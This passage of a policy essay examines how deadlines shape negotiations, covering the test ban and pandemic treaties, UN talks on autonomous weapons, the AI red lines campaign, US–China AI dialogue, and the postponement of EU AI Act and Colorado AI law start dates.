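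Tedros's advice makes sense if governments can revise the system later, but the delegates are right to be cautious if they expect the first version to be hard to change. In mid-November the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), but there was still no deal. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the current target as May 2027. If governments meet it, they will have taken almost five and a half years to complete the agreement and will still have to ratify it.

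### Two ways of putting off a dispute

The test ban negotiators in Geneva settled the substance, including what the treaty banned and how to detect violations, but adopted a condition for entry into force that might never be met. For the pandemic agreement, negotiators at WHO agreed on the outline of an exchange and postponed the terms.

| | Test ban | Pandemic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Target date | September 1996 | May 2024 |
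| Adoption | September 1996 | May 2025 |
| What the deadline helped produce | A complete ban and a monitoring system | A general agreement, after an extension |
| What remained unresolved | How to get all 44 named countries to ratify | Terms for sharing pathogens and benefits |
| Next step | Nine more ratifications | Adoption of the annex, then ratifications |

The pandemic agreement may be easier to rescue, because a working group is still meeting and has a new date. The test ban provides for conferences to encourage ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement that all 44 countries ratify. However, the test ban's negotiators left something that countries could use in the meantime. Without the pandemic agreement's annex, governments have no agreed system for exchanging pathogens and vaccines, which was one of the main reasons for having the treaty.

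Deferral also affects who has bargaining power afterward. Countries cannot sign the pandemic agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. This rule protects the countries that expect to supply pathogens. If the rest of the agreement could take effect first, wealthy governments might get the better disease surveillance they wanted and lose interest in sharing vaccines. Non-nuclear countries took a similar risk when they made the NPT permanent in return for a promise. However, the rule also delays the parts of the pandemic agreement that governments have already settled.

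Separating one issue from the rest also leaves negotiators less to trade. Before May 2025, a government could in principle have accepted weaker language on technology transfer in return for firmer guarantees on vaccines. Now it would have to reopen the main text for that trade. The working group can still make trades within the annex, but this may be harder because access and benefits are the two issues its members disagree about most.

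### Alternatives to a deal

Da Conceição-Heldt's *Embedding Global Governance on Time*, a study of the deadlocked Doha round of World Trade Organization talks, offers a partial check on these two cases. It found that explicit deadlines led to more concessions only when the major players had no good alternatives, such as bilateral or regional trade deals. It also found that the talks were less likely to succeed late in an election cycle.

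The first finding fits much of the test-ban history. In early 1995 the nuclear powers had no good substitute for the NPT, and they made concessions before the conference. India could stay outside the test ban and keep its option to build weapons, so the 1996 deadline put little pressure on it. In the pandemic talks, some participants think manufacturers could obtain genetic sequences even without an agreement, a view that Pakistan's delegate disputed in November. Governments that hold this view have less to lose by missing another deadline.

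China fits this explanation less well. It could also have stayed out of the test ban, yet it dropped its demand to allow nuclear explosions for civilian purposes and signed the treaty. Isolation may have been worse for China than for India, but that is easier to say now that we know China signed and India didn't. To predict whether a deadline will work, negotiators would have to judge each government's alternatives beforehand, when governments have a reason to exaggerate how well they could do without a deal.

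The evidence on elections is mixed. France delayed the test-ban talks until after its presidential election, much as Simsek and Yildiz's model of optimistic negotiators would predict. But President Clinton signed the finished treaty on September 24, 1996, six weeks before he was up for reelection. Neither his signature nor the deadline secured enough votes in the Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999.

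## Dates set for international agreements on AI

Governments are about to miss two deadlines for international agreements on AI, both at the end of 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set one, for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A campaign led by civil society groups set the other, for worldwide bans, which it calls "red lines", on the most dangerous uses and behaviors of AI. Neither Guterres nor the campaign could penalize governments for missing the deadline.

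### What Guterres asked for

In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper of July 2023, Guterres urged states to "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. That October, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked world leaders to launch negotiations and finish them by 2026. Later accounts differ on whether the deadline was for starting or finishing negotiations, sometimes within one article. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, but also mentions his hopes for a legally binding deal that year.

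The confusion is understandable, because the goal for 2026 shrank from finishing a treaty to beginning one, which was the most anyone could still hope for by that autumn.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument and report to the Convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN General Assembly also passed a resolution on the subject each year. The votes in its disarmament committee were lopsided:

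| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

None of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations, which probably made them easier to support. The first asked Guterres to collect governments' views, and the second arranged two days of consultations in New York. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first and opposed the third.

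### The Geneva conference

By September 2026 the experts had agreed on their draft elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the experts' report "is not the ceiling, it is the floor". More than 70 states declared they were willing to start negotiating a binding treaty in November, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty.

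Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, describes a timetable proposed by a group of states led by Ireland. Experts would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The existing group had been meeting for about ten days a year. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposing any timetable for a binding instrument. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war.

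Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push at the conference for a treaty within one year. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The talks ran into overtime on Friday, the last scheduled day, and negotiators were already considering a non-binding deal (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). The bid for a treaty mandate failed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

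The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". They did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.

### A deadline that pressed on the wrong side

The Convention's 128 members decide by consensus. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported support well above the September figure. If all 98 belong to the Convention, they make up 77 percent of its members, but they still could not open negotiations if another member objected.

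Having no treaty also suited the states that objected. If 2026 ended without one, the general laws of war would still apply, and the main military powers could keep developing autonomous weapons much as before. Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model predicts no last-minute settlements when the parties lose nothing by missing the deadline. Agreement was even harder to reach here than in the model, because their buyer and seller both gain from some possible deal, whereas Russia seems to have preferred no treaty to any that the majority wanted.

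The end of the conference was a harder deadline, but mostly for the treaty's supporters. The experts' mandate ran only until the review conference, so a complete breakdown would probably have left no body to continue the talks. Russia could accept that more easily than the seven countries, which gave up the word "negotiate" in the early hours of Saturday.

Russia refused to negotiate but agreed to two more years of meetings, possibly to keep the talks in the CCW, where it has a veto. Governments that want to move to another forum have a harder time persuading the rest to follow while the CCW is working on an instrument. This explanation of Russia's motives is a guess.

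Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", while conceding that it could also be viewed less favourably. The new mandate does go further than the earlier one, since it covers the instrument itself and not only elements of one, and every member accepted it, including the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it a "watered-down mandate". Løvold points out that opponents could still use delaying tactics at a later meeting to stop the instrument from becoming a binding protocol.

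The campaigners seem closer to the truth about timing. The 2028 date depends on the same veto and the same default outcome as the 2026 date, so it will probably work no better unless some government's interests change. As the weapons spread, armies that fear being attacked by autonomous drones may come to want limits, but armies that have come to rely on them will find limits harder to accept. According to ABC News, activists believe that autonomous armed drones have already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. The main argument for an early date is that rules would be easiest to agree on before the drones are widely used, and two more years of talks use up some of that time.

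### The red lines campaign

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to ensure that these were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

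The campaign's organizers chose 2026 based on forecasts that AI systems could become able to copy themselves and spread across the internet without human help as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. They argue that waiting longer could leave less room for effective action, both technically and politically. A date chosen this way reflects when rules would be useful, but not how long governments need to write them. The campaign allowed about 15 months, roughly as long as the final stage alone of the chemical weapons negotiations.

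The campaign gives examples of what governments could prohibit, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or building systems that humans cannot shut down, but leaves the exact choice to scientists and diplomats. That probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagree about the details, but it left the hardest work, agreeing on what to prohibit, for the 15 months.

The call was for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the steps its organizers proposed would have produced only the beginning of talks by then. They suggested that governments endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Guterres's date also changed from a deadline for an agreement to one for starting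 talks, but that took three years, while the organizers included both goals on the same page.

A deadline can do little to speed up the work of defining a red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on an OECD website, compares a ban on AI copying itself without permission with a ban on "power-seeking". The first concerns fairly identifiable actions, but the second is much harder to define because an AI system may gather computing power or information for a harmless purpose that its user chose. The essay also concludes that developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems would not cross the red lines.

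The essay argues against waiting for better science. Nuclear regulators can set a required level of safety before a company knows how to build a plant that meets it, and the essay proposes that governments treat AI the same way. This approach answers the doubt about proof better than the doubt about definitions, because governments can require proof that does not yet exist but cannot usefully enforce a prohibition whose meaning they dispute.

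The organizers' account of progress up to mid-2026 lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Participants repeatedly named the same six areas of risk, including help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and offensive hacking. The account mentions a workshop during the India summit but does not mention any government endorsing red lines there. As of early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached the kind of agreement the campaign asked for.

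### The Trump–Xi summit

A meeting between leaders can serve as a deadline even if nobody calls it one, because officials need something for them to announce. President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, when conditions seemed fairly favorable for an agreement on AI. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Anthropic had announced a precautionary slowdown of its AI development that month, and OpenAI had also cut back. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda (Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026)). Officials from the two countries discussed AI just before the visit (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

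The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The second summit, four months later, added the November date and the incident channel.

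*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes slightly different statements from the two governments. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November". Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the launch of the dialogue by November 11. Six days later, the November talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

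The prospect of having no deal put little pressure on either leader to go further, since both countries would keep developing AI, which each sees as important to its economic and military strength. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

The September deadline also put less pressure on negotiators because more summits were coming soon. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi confirmed in Washington that they would meet twice more in 2026, so anything they left out in September could wait a few months. Frequent meetings do have an obvious benefit for two rivals who might need to handle an AI accident together.

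A summit can plausibly speed up an agreement like the incident channel, because neither country would have to slow down and both could benefit. A limit on training or releasing powerful models would need definitions and a way to check compliance, which officials could not have worked out in a few days before a state visit.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain plans to seek an international agreement on AI when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, which is close to what the red lines campaign wanted a year earlier.

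A host has some influence over timing because it runs the meetings, circulates the drafts and can begin work many months before the leaders arrive. However, the G20 normally adopts its declarations by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. The guests also know that a summit that produces nothing would embarrass the host more than them, so Britain may face more pressure to weaken the compact than the others face to accept a strong one.

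The plan could also delay rules that Britain can make alone. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), from Business Quarter, reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. If the compact is late, the bill may be late too. Britain could avoid this by setting a date for the bill that does not depend on the G20.

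### Could willing states make a date bind?

The 2026 dates brought some results short of agreement. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty now have a coalition of dozens of governments and draft elements that every CCW member accepted. Guterres's deadline may have helped them attract attention, but other factors also contributed. The CCW holds a review conference about every five years, and the experts had to report to the 2026 conference regardless of his deadline. The war in Ukraine has also shown governments what drones can do.

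States with a draft and a coalition can begin negotiating outside the CCW, as they have done twice after frustrating talks there. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 of them did. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo pledged to conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by 2008, and they also met their deadline. Their pledge used almost the same words Guterres used in 2023.

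The Ottawa and Oslo dates worked partly because no opponent could veto the text. In the CCW, a reluctant government can expect its refusal to prevent a treaty, but in Ottawa and Oslo it had to expect the others to write one without it. The US Senate had faced similar pressure over the Chemical Weapons Convention. The states that set the dates had also joined because they wanted a treaty, so they would have been disappointed to miss the deadline.

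States willing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons could do so independently or turn to the General Assembly, as Australia did to get around India's veto of the test ban. But support would probably shrink. Some governments that back a treaty in principle may want to stay in a forum that includes the major military powers, and voting for consultations is much easier than voting for binding rules.

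More seriously, such a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The landmine ban still reduced the use of mines for more than two decades and put pressure on some countries outside it. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Nigeria's defense minister, Christopher Musa, addressed the same difficulty at a September 2026 meeting on autonomous weapons, saying that rules must assure states that restraint will not harm their legitimate security interests.

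The problem would be worse for rules on the most capable AI models, because most of the companies that build them are American or Chinese. A coalition of willing states could not directly limit training in those countries, but its members could agree on conditions for selling or using the models in their own markets. They could also share reports of AI incidents and pay for independent testing, which would benefit them even if nobody else took part. A firm date seems realistic for measures like these. The coalition could also draft a limit that is useful only if both the United States and China accept it, but it could not bind them to a date.

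## Legal start dates and their postponement

A law's start date sets deadlines for putting the law into practice rather than for agreeing on it. Before that date, experts have to write technical guidance, governments have to appoint inspectors and companies have to change their products. If some of them are late, lawmakers must either let the rules begin anyway or agree on a new date before the old one comes.

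The European Union has kept some start dates in its AI Act and postponed others. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but most of its rules were to begin later, in stages. The EU kept the 2025 start date for rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, although the guidance was late. It moved the start date for rules on many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

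### A code finished ten weeks late

From August 2, 2025, companies offering general-purpose models in the EU had to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Companies with the most capable models also had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make weapons. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, due by May 2, 2025. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive, with comments from roughly a thousand participants. They published a third draft on March 11 and the final text on July 10, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began.

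The final text was simpler than the third draft. It had ten commitments on safety and security instead of 16, largely because the drafters merged related ones. They also dropped a copyright measure under which companies would have checked how datasets supplied by others had been collected. The core of the safety chapter hardly changed. Both versions listed the same four risks for companies to assess (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and required outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

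The drafters seem to have used the extra time mostly to edit the text, and also to make at least one concession to AI companies. But seven of the 17 weeks between the two versions came before the May 2 deadline, so comparing them doesn't show how much of this the drafters would have done by then anyway.

The code's drafters missed a deadline that had few consequences and finished shortly before a more important one in August 2025, which looks like a mild deadline effect. But even the August deadline was less strict than it appeared. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows that the penalties that began that month did not include fines for providers of general-purpose models, and that enforcement started a year later. Companies had seen the code for only three weeks by August, but they had another year to adjust to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it that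 summer, while Meta refused.

### The standards that did not arrive

The high-risk rules cover two groups of systems. The first is AI for uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education, policing and border control. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products, such as medical devices and toys, that other EU laws already regulate. The rules were to begin on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products.

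The rules require, among other things, good data, human oversight and robustness, but a company may not know how robust its system must be. Technical standards are supposed to spell this out. If a company follows a "harmonized" standard, one that the EU has officially recognized, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed that too. The four-month extension was unlikely to help much, because the original deadline had already passed and most of the work remained.

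Many governments were also behind in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and in February 2026 Germany was still asking for more time. The Commission missed its own deadline of February 2, 2026, for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Denmark raised the missed deadline that month in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects written comments from 21 governments.

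### The trigger that lawmakers rejected

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on November 19, would have replaced the fixed start date with one that depended on a Commission decision. The Commission would first have to decide that companies had enough support, which could be standards, other technical specifications or its own guidelines. Rules for the listed uses would begin six months after that decision, and rules for AI in products twelve months after it. If the decision came late or never, the rules would begin on fixed long-stop dates.

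If D is the date of the Commission's decision, then

start for listed uses = the earlier of D + 6 months and December 2, 2027

start for AI in products = the earlier of D + 12 months and August 2, 2028

| Commission's decision | Listed uses begin | AI in products begins |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| February 1, 2027 | August 1, 2027 | February 1, 2028 |
| September 1, 2027, or later | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
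| Never | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A company making hiring software could therefore have faced a start date anywhere within a period of many months, and had only six months' notice of it. Germany agreed that standards had to come first, but told the other governments that the mechanism risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". It also wanted to know what would count as adequate support, and thought member states should have more say in judging it because their authorities would police most high-risk systems. Estonia and Ireland asked for fixed dates for similar reasons.

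Parliament's committees reached the same view in March 2026. They chose fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026) adds that the committees wanted the Commission to have its support measures ready in time to prevent another delay.

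Businesses disagreed about how to set the start date. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to the availability of standards and guidance, and that telecom companies wanted a full year after the standards appeared. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. Rules without guidance are probably a greater risk for a small firm with no compliance department, while a large company planning products years ahead may care more about knowing the date.

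Parliament and the Council (the body representing national governments) chose the Commission's long-stop dates, the latest possible under its proposal, as the fixed start dates. This made the timing certain but ruled out an earlier start. That may have been a small loss, because by October 2026 the EU had published only one harmonized standard, on how companies manage quality, and the rest were still in development. Under its proposal, the Commission could have started the rules earlier based on its guidelines alone, but companies would have objected strongly.

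Fixed dates also give companies a reason to finish standards quickly, provided they believe the dates will hold. The governments did not dwell on this advantage in their comments. Company employees do much of the work in standards committees. Under a trigger, slow work on standards delays the rules, so a company that dislikes the rules gains from stalling, at least until the long-stop date. With a fixed date, the rules apply even if the standards are not ready, which is mostly a problem for the companies themselves.

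Austria proposed instead to start the rules on time but postpone the penalties. Authorities could then have advised companies and asked for corrections without fining them, much as happened with general-purpose models in 2025. Other governments did not take up the proposal. Keeping the original date would have made the EU look more reliable, but a company would still have been breaking the law if it failed to meet a requirement that nobody had yet explained in detail.

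The Commission never formally compared these options. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no alternatives worth testing. That argument is hard to accept, because fixed dates, a trigger and a delay in penalties were all being considered within three months. The Commission did estimate that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt, but this leaves out any harm the delay causes to the people the rules were meant to protect.

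### Negotiating against the clock

To postpone the rules, Parliament and the Council had to pass a new law before August 2, 2026. Otherwise, the rules for the listed uses would begin automatically. The deadline was fairly hard because neither side could cancel it alone, and if they passed the law in the autumn, companies would already have spent months with duties but no standards, while some countries had no authority to enforce those duties.

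Both sides also wanted to avoid this outcome, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the states blocking a treaty could easily accept having none. The Council settled its position on March 13, and Parliament followed on March 26 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both proposed the same new start dates. If the law had changed only those dates, they could probably have finished in April.

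But the bill also covered other issues, and each side could use the other's fear of missing the August deadline to press for what it wanted on them. Finland had warned in February that adding new prohibitions would push adoption "ever closer to the start of August 2026". Belgium supported the proposed ban on sexual deepfakes but did not want it to delay the rest of the bill.

The talks nearly failed over a different issue, Parliament's wish to take AI in products such as medical devices, toys, connected cars and industrial machinery largely out of the Act. Parliament argued that other laws already covered those products. The Council refused the change, and consumer and rights groups argued that the other laws did not deal properly with the risks of AI. Matheson's *Provisional agreement reached on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) recounts that the talks collapsed over this in late April.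 The negotiators reached a deal about a week later, in the early hours of Thursday, May 7.

| Issue | Parliament wanted | Council wanted | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start dates | December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 | The same | The same |
| AI in regulated products | Largely covered by other laws | Still covered by the Act | Only machinery moves to its own safety law |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | By November 2, 2026 | By February 2, 2027 | By December 2, 2026 |
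| "Nudifier" apps | Ban | Ban | Ban from December 2, 2026 |

Parliament conceded the most on the issue that had caused the collapse, though it got more than the table shows. The negotiators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a connected oven whose AI only improves its cooking, for example, should not count as high-risk. They left part of the dispute to the Commission, telling it to decide by August 2, 2027 which of the Act's duties AI makers can skip because another product law already protects people equally well. Governments at the World Health Organization similarly left their hardest question for an annex.

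The deal that negotiators reached on May 7 still had to become law by August 2. Lawyers had to check the text, both institutions had to vote, and the EU had to publish the result in its Official Journal. The law entered into force three days after publication, 81 days after the deal. At that pace, a deal reached after about May 13 would have come too late. The negotiators could probably have shortened the formal steps a little, but in practice they settled within about a week of their real deadline. The collapse in April may even have helped by showing both sides that failure was possible.

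The dates appear in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The two presidents signed it on July 8, the Official Journal published it on July 24, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before the rules would have started. (European Parliament Research gives May 29 as the date of adoption, which is before either vote.)

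Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. "No" votes had barely risen since March, but abstentions had increased more than sevenfold. Some members who abstained may have disliked the compromise but not wanted to be responsible for missing August 2, although the totals alone cannot show their reasons.

### A new ban in a law about delay

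The Commission's proposal did not address nudifier apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The subject became urgent early in 2026 after a scandal over sexualized images made with the Grok chatbot. Spain proposed a ban, and both institutions took it up.

The new ban covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell systems intended for either purpose, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it. Users break the law if they deliberately make the images. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, less than a year after the scandal. By contrast, the Commission proposed the high-risk rules in 2021, and they will not apply before the end of 2027.

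The deadline seems to have helped, since a bill that had to pass by August was a good place to add a popular measure, and a separate proposal might have taken years. The speed made the deal less precise, and it was reportedly unclear at the time whether pictures of people in bikinis would count. The final text says that intimate parts must be visible, or the person must appear in a sexual act. That answers most of the question but leaves others open, such as which safeguards are "reasonable". Still, negotiators in a hurry added something of value here instead of cutting it, because they already agreed on the aim and had a specific harm to address.

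### Did Brussels only buy time?

The regulation justifies the postponement by stating that an August start would have been expensive and chaotic, because companies had no standards to follow and some countries had no authorities to supervise them.

Laura Caroli, who worked on the original Act in the European Parliament, accepts only part of this. Her *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* points out that harmonized standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act can legally apply without the standards. It does need national enforcement, and she considers the governments' delays an even bigger factor than the standards. If she is right, the governments that voted for the postponement were partly excusing their own delays.

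Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". In her view, the Act's main problems lie in its design, and a new date cannot fix them. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Too few organizations are qualified to inspect products under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in August 2026 for lack of a standard may still be waiting for it in December 2027, and the uncertainty favors firms that can afford many lawyers.

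Raposo is persuasive about the design, but her conclusion is too sweeping. The amendment did change some substance, including the safety-component definition and the rules for inspecting products that fall under several laws, and she welcomes its nudifier ban. Extra time also helps if people use it, because a committee halfway through a standard needs more months even if the law behind it is flawed. The case for postponement therefore depends largely on what happens before December 2027. Progress so far is not encouraging, with one standard published after nearly three and a half years of work.

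The delay's most lasting effect, which neither argument addresses, seems to be on systems put on the market before the high-risk rules begin. The rules do not apply to these systems unless their makers later change the design significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that postponement could therefore leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules.

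Suppose a company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in October 2026. Under the original date it would have had to comply from the first sale, but now it is exempt and can go on selling new copies after December 2027 as long as the design stays the same. The postponement thus gave companies another 16 months to launch exempt systems, and a reason to launch before the new date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Spain wanted the same cut-off for private users, but the final law does not include one.

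The exemption may matter less for AI than for products such as elevators, because companies often update their software and a big enough update ends the exemption. But a company might hold back a useful improvement, including one that makes the system safer, to stay exempt. How often this happens will depend on how strictly the authorities interpret a "significant" change.

### Colorado's three dates

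In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. The law required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May with reservations and asked lawmakers to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

Colorado's lawmakers failed to agree on a rewrite of the Act in the regular session of 2025. They tried again to negotiate a substantial rewrite that August, in a special session called mainly to deal with the state budget. The talks broke down over who should be liable when AI discriminates, so the lawmakers agreed only to postpone the start date to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, weeks before that date, they replaced the Act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, so the original duties never took effect. The new law relies more on telling people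 when automated systems have influenced a decision about them, and it is due to begin on January 1, 2027.

Here too, an approaching start date twice got lawmakers to act. The first time, they had little time and no agreement on substance, so they postponed the date, which was the only change they could all accept. By the second time, they had used the extra months to reach a compromise. Whether the compromise is a better law depends on whether one thinks the original duties were workable, but people who had expected protection against discrimination got less protection and had to wait longer for it.

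The EU has not gone nearly so far, since most of its high-risk requirements remain in place. But Colorado shows that a postponement can help a rule's opponents even if it doesn't change the text, because they get another chance to change it before anyone has seen how the rule works in practice.

### Believing the next date

A postponement also affects how seriously people take the new date. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that lawmakers are "firm", in which case they postpone a given start date only 10 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance that they are "flexible" and postpone 80 percent of the time. It then expects a postponement with probability

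0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 24%

If the lawmakers do postpone, the chance that they are firm falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / 0.24 = 33%

and the chance that they will postpone the next date as well rises to

0.33 × 0.1 + 0.67 × 0.8 = 57%

These numbers are invented, but postponements could affect real companies' behavior in the same way. If being unprepared when the rules begin would cost the company twice as much as preparing, and preparation is wasted if the date moves, the company should prepare only if it thinks a postponement is less than 50 percent likely. It would therefore prepare before the first postponement but wait after it. If many companies wait, lawmakers will hear again that businesses aren't ready as the next date approaches, which makes another postponement more likely.

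The company learns much less from the first postponement if the lawmakers had a good excuse. Suppose that even firm lawmakers would postpone 60 percent of the time when standards are missing. After the first postponement, the company still thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the lawmakers are firm. If the standards are ready next time, it puts the chance of another postponement at only about 28 percent, hardly more than at the start. So the EU can probably keep its credibility if the missing standards were the true reason for the delay and if they exist by the end of 2027. If they are missing again, companies will be able to point to both the earlier postponement and the same excuse.

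The EU has already given companies one reason to doubt its word. In July 2025, when dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, a Commission spokesman publicly ruled out any pause or grace period. Four months later, the Commission proposed both a delay for the high-risk rules and a grace period for marking AI-generated content. Companies that had believed the spokesman and spent money early might reasonably have regretted it.

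The new law states an aim of avoiding further delays and says the Commission should have support for companies ready "in due time", but it does not say what happens if the support is late. In one small improvement, lawmakers did not postpone the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on high-risk systems, after Denmark noticed that an earlier draft delayed it along with everything else. The Commission must also publish separate guidance for makers of AI in regulated products by August 1, 2027. Missing that deadline, or the August 2 deadline for reducing overlaps with other laws, would be an early warning that the December start date may be at risk.

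Another sign to watch for is a proposal for a second postponement. The 2026 amendment entered into force 250 days after the Commission proposed it. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another postponement by late March 2027 for it to take effect before December 2. If spring passes without a proposal, the December date will be more likely to hold, though not certain to. In 2025 the EU postponed its rules on corporate sustainability reporting in only about seven weeks, because it put the new dates in a separate bill and left the arguments about substance for later.

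## Commitments that expire or come up for review

Negotiators who are unsure how a rule will work out can set a date for it to expire unless they renew it, or a date to review it while it stays in force.

A deadlock over renewing an expiring rule benefits parties that want to be free of it, while a deadlock at a review benefits those that prefer the rule as it stands. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention failed to agree on a final report at their review conferences in 2018 and 2023, but the treaty remained in force. If it had needed every member's consent to continue, it could have ended in either year.

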